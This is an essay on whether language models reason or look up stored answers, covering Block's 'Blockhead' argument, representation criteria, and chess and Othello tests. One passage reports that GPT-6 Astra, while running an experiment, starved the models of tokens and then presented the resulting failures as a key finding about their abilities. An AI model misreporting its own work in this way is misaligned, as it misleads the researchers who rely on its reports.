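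Test organisers have begun to look for such failures. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to measure what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. The research group Epoch AI has already tried something similar with machine learning.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique that would match one in a recent paper the models had never seen. That paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found.

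The recombination account would predict this result if the technique was far from anything the models knew. But this is only one technique, and the models were also at a disadvantage because training experiments are slow, expensive and noisy, so they could check far fewer ideas than they could in mathematics. The low score may reflect how few ideas they could check as much as a lack of inventiveness.

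Epoch tested models on its staff's work, and the results suggest that models also search less than they could. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

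The lookup view would lead us to expect models to reuse ideas, but relying on first attempts is a different weakness. A model that stops at its first attempt isn't doing the long search that the recombination account requires, whatever methods it has stored. Long search also works only if the model can tell a good result from a bad one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its own experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that no proof checker would have caught.

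## What lookup would mean for claims about reasoning

If a model only looked up answers it had already stored, few people would say it had reasoned, however good the answers were. Philosophers debated the reasons for this long before language models existed, when they argued about the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

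### A machine that stores every conversation

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". McDermott (2013) quotes them in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* and credits McCarthy with being the first to mention, in passing, a program that looks up its side of the conversation in a table.

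Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) works out the idea in detail. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team that records every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The team can give the machine a personality by writing the replies a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

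Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument has four steps:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything were enough for intelligence, every system with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. The capacity is therefore not enough, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

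He defends the third step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it.

Block thinks a machine could be intelligent without working as people do, as could Martians with quite different mental processes. He rules out one kind of process and admits he can't say exactly what "richness" the table lacks, so his argument leaves open whether retrieval by resemblance or a large set of heuristics would count as intelligent.

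McDermott rejects the third step. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. If scientists had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, an automatic procedure could keep making such replacements until only a table was left, so no team of writers would be needed. The table would also need to store how long she pauses, since she would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original model should attribute them to the table too.

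This is a good reply to the claim that a table must be trivial, but it doesn't show when the thinking took place, since filling a table takes work that reading it doesn't. A language model that only returned other people's answers from its training text would be more like Jones than like an optimised Aunt Bertha.

### Why the size of the table matters

Block's table could never exist, since by his rough estimate it would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and even an imaginary counterexample refutes a definition.

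Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot respond, in a passage McDermott quotes, that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their account, he needed to claim only that any machine that does well on his test in the real world thinks, and nobody can build the lookup table in the real world. Dowe and Hajek would add to the test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

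Block had already answered a similar proposal. He argued that excluding the table because its demands grow exponentially relies on a fact about the inside of the machine, so anyone who does this has conceded that the inside matters. He is right, but a researcher who wants to know how a real model works can readily accept that. Behaviour can't logically exclude a table by itself, but it can exclude one in practice when combined with a limit on storage.

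Correct answers rule out lookup when a tester picks questions at random from a range far larger than the system could store, such as sums of ten-digit numbers. They don't rule it out when the questions are few or predictable, or when an encoder does most of the computation before the lookup. We also can't tell from them what process a compact system uses instead. Block suggests that a fairly small store of conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. He has in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program picked out key words such as "father" and replied, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

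### Yetman's four conditions

To show that a model does more than match inputs with outputs, researchers can look for internal states that stand for something. Yetman gives four conditions which, if a state meets all of them, make it a representation of some feature:

- **Information:** knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use this information to guide what it does.
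- **Behaviour:** using the information enables behaviour that concerns the feature and stays reliable when conditions change a little.
- **Role:** the state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

A street map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the city's streets and the ink used to print it. A driver uses only the information about the streets to choose a route, so for the driver, the map represents only the streets.

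Yetman thinks Othello-GPT meets the conditions. Researchers read the board from the model's activations and also altered those activations so that one square changed from the opponent's colour to the player's. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But the model doesn't always depend on this representation. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often selects a move before it has computed the board.

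Yetman does not claim that all four conditions are necessary, so a state that misses one might still be a representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider five conditions drawn from rival theories. Two, carrying information and affecting behaviour, overlap with Yetman's. The other three are that the states take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, that their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, and that they arose through a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five, counting training as a selection process, but they find the evidence on whether models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

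A state that meets Yetman's conditions refutes the claim that a model contains only stored pairs of prompts and answers. But a model can have a representation without reasoning with it, so researchers still have to find out what the model does with the state.

### Are language models Blockheads?

Philosophers call Block's machine "Blockhead". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, treat the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, which researchers should accept unless the evidence refutes it. If models were Blockheads, their exam results would mean no more than those of a student who had found the answer key online. Millière and Buckner conclude that models are "more than mere Blockheads", because they can blend patterns from their training data into new text. They add that models can repeat long stretches of that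 data, and that the case against the Blockhead view depends on internal mechanisms that researchers are "only beginning to understand".

Their later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), makes the firmer but narrower claim that models "are not Blockheads in a literal sense", since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

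These two facts refute the literal version, but they prove little else. Even a program that has learned only which word follows which can write a sentence nobody has written before. Millière and Buckner therefore also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that the output is new but says models interpolate. On this view, models do well on tasks close to their training examples and can't be relied on elsewhere.

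Much of the evidence fits this sceptic's view. Models from 2026 often answered riddles altered to remove the trick as if it were still there, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made far more illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions than in familiar ones. A model that understood the task should not depend so heavily on having seen something similar before.

The sceptic can also question the written steps that make newer models look like reasoners. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues in which the logical validity of a model's steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. A person working through a proof on paper relies on each line to write the next. A model may lay out its steps in the same way without relying on them, so a convincing derivation is weak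 evidence that the model followed it.

The sceptic has to explain what counts as "close". Gemini 3 Pro solved large, disguised block puzzles that resemble stored ones only in the method that solves them, not in their wording or arrangement of blocks. If sharing a method is enough to make two tasks close, then interpolation includes applying a known method to a new case, which most people would call generalising.

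Millière and Buckner don't give a single verdict on whether models reason. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why it may be a mistake to give one on the related question of whether models understand. One model can contain memorised fragments, shallow heuristics and compact general circuits, so they recommend asking which of these handles a particular task.

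### Recall as part of reasoning

People retrieve answers too. To multiply 47 by 8, most adults remember that 4 × 8 is 32 and 7 × 8 is 56, then add 320 and 56 to get 376. They look up both products, but they still have to break the problem into parts and combine the results.

Practice also turns calculation into memory. A child who works out 6 + 7 by counting on fingers will eventually just know that it is 13. In the psychologist Gordon Logan's instance theory, each solved problem leaves its own memory, and when the problem comes up again, the person answers by recall or by calculation, whichever finishes first. More practice leaves more memories, so recall usually finishes first. This resembles Michie's memo functions. An adult who remembers 6 + 7 still counts as able to add, because they can work out sums they don't remember.

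Whether retrieval excludes reasoning depends on how much of the answer the system retrieves. If it retrieves the complete answer, it has not reasoned about that question on that occasion, though it may be able to. If it retrieves parts and combines them in a way that would also work for other parts, retrieval is one step in a longer process.

Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of philosophical views about what else reasoning requires. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs or similar attitudes, they can't reason in this sense even if they never look anything up.

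Nicholas Shea contrasts transitions that depend on their particular content with those that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those words, whereas the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" works for any p and q. Fetching a stored answer also depends on particular content, so Shea's distinction is the closest match to the one between lookup and computation.

Buckner's own account is more permissive, allowing some reasoning by similarity, without logical rules or sentence-like representations, as long as a general procedure that responds to structure guides it. Some retrieval by resemblance might qualify, but repeating memorised pairs would not. Showing that a model computes its answers, as a pocket calculator does, therefore doesn't settle whether it reasons.

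### From a test score to a claim about reasoning

A test result can support claims of very different strength. Each claim in the table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right on these prompts | Its score on them | Whether it had stored the answers |
| The model is right on this class of problems | Its score on new problems drawn at random from the whole class | Whether it uses one procedure or many partial rules |
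| The model carries out this procedure | Changes to its internal steps that alter the answer as the procedure predicts | Whether it uses the procedure on other kinds of prompt |
| The model reasons | A definition of reasoning, and evidence that the model's process meets it | Whether the definition is a good one |

A tester who wants to generalise from a set of prompts to a whole class of problems should define the class before seeing the results. A tester can use a random sample to check the claim that a model "adds two whole numbers of up to ten digits", but not the claim that it "can do arithmetic". The sample has to be new to the model, include long and unusual cases, and be large enough to reveal rare errors. A model that is wrong 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 200 problems out of 200 right, so a perfect score shows that errors are rare but not that the model never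 makes them.

Evidence about a procedure has to come from inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe a standard called causal abstraction, in which researchers match the model's internal states to the quantities in a procedure. Changing a state should then have the same effect as changing the matching quantity. For example, the school method for 36 + 59 carries a 1. If the model uses this method, setting the state for that carry to 0 should make it answer 85. If the model had stored 95 as the answer to the whole sum, no state would behave this way. In practice the match is usually only approximate, and researchers may find a collection of heuristics rather than one algorithm.

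Finding the carry inside the model would not show that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, even though the word plays no part in what the pond does.

The last claim in the table also raises a problem with tests designed for people. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether the reader understands that people can hold false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories, and the models did much worse. Millière and Buckner point out that even a model that passed the changed versions might not have the ability that the test measures in children. Psychologists interpret a child's score using separate evidence about how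 children come to understand other minds, and they have no such evidence for language models.

### One score taken step by step

In Pleiss and colleagues' chess test, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in familiar positions. This score alone supports only the claim that GPT-5 gives legal moves in the positions tested, because its training text could easily have contained a legal reply to each.

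GPT-5 did equally well in the intermediate positions, which were missing from the database of master games, so it probably wasn't looking up stored replies. The result also extends the claim to early-game positions reachable by legal play as a class.

The claim can't extend to every position, because GPT-5 still made some illegal moves when the pieces stood on random squares. Nearly all of these occurred when the player to move was in check, so the results support the narrower claim that GPT-5 nearly always moves legally when it is not in check. The researchers chose the positions before they noticed that check mattered, so a new sample would test this narrower claim better.

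The best explanation of GPT-5's scores is that it applies the rules of chess, but nobody has observed it doing so. To show this, researchers would have to find its internal record of the board, change a piece and see whether its moves changed to match, as they did with Othello-GPT. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights. Even if GPT-5 does apply the rules, that would not show that it reasons well about which move to choose, since its moves on the random boards were still poor.

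### Why one failure doesn't prove lookup

The illegal moves refute the claim that GPT-5 is reliable in all positions, but they don't show that it looks up its moves in the others. Yetman illustrates the difference with Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to take her to the school. If she arrives without them, she may have had no map, or she may have had an accurate one and found the roads closed.

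A model can fail an altered problem for reasons other than lookup. The altered problem may be harder, its wording may allow two answers, or the model may lose track of unfamiliar names. The model may also be using a method that is general only within limits. For example, counting around a circle of ten steps gives correct last digits in base 10 but not in base 9.

People, too, can follow a rule in one case and fail to follow it in another. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they believe the conclusion, although it doesn't follow from the premises. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. Another study that Millière and Buckner cite suggests a mechanism. The models had a circuit that handled such arguments whatever their content, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the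 network could override it. The wrong answer then comes from stored knowledge, even though the model also contains a general procedure.

This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone can blame a failure on some outside difficulty. Millière and Buckner note that such an explanation needs its own evidence, for people as well as for models. The effect of check on GPT-5's errors is one example. A failure is better evidence of lookup when the altered problem is no harder than the original, the model does well on other new problems of equal difficulty, and its wrong answer would be correct for the original.
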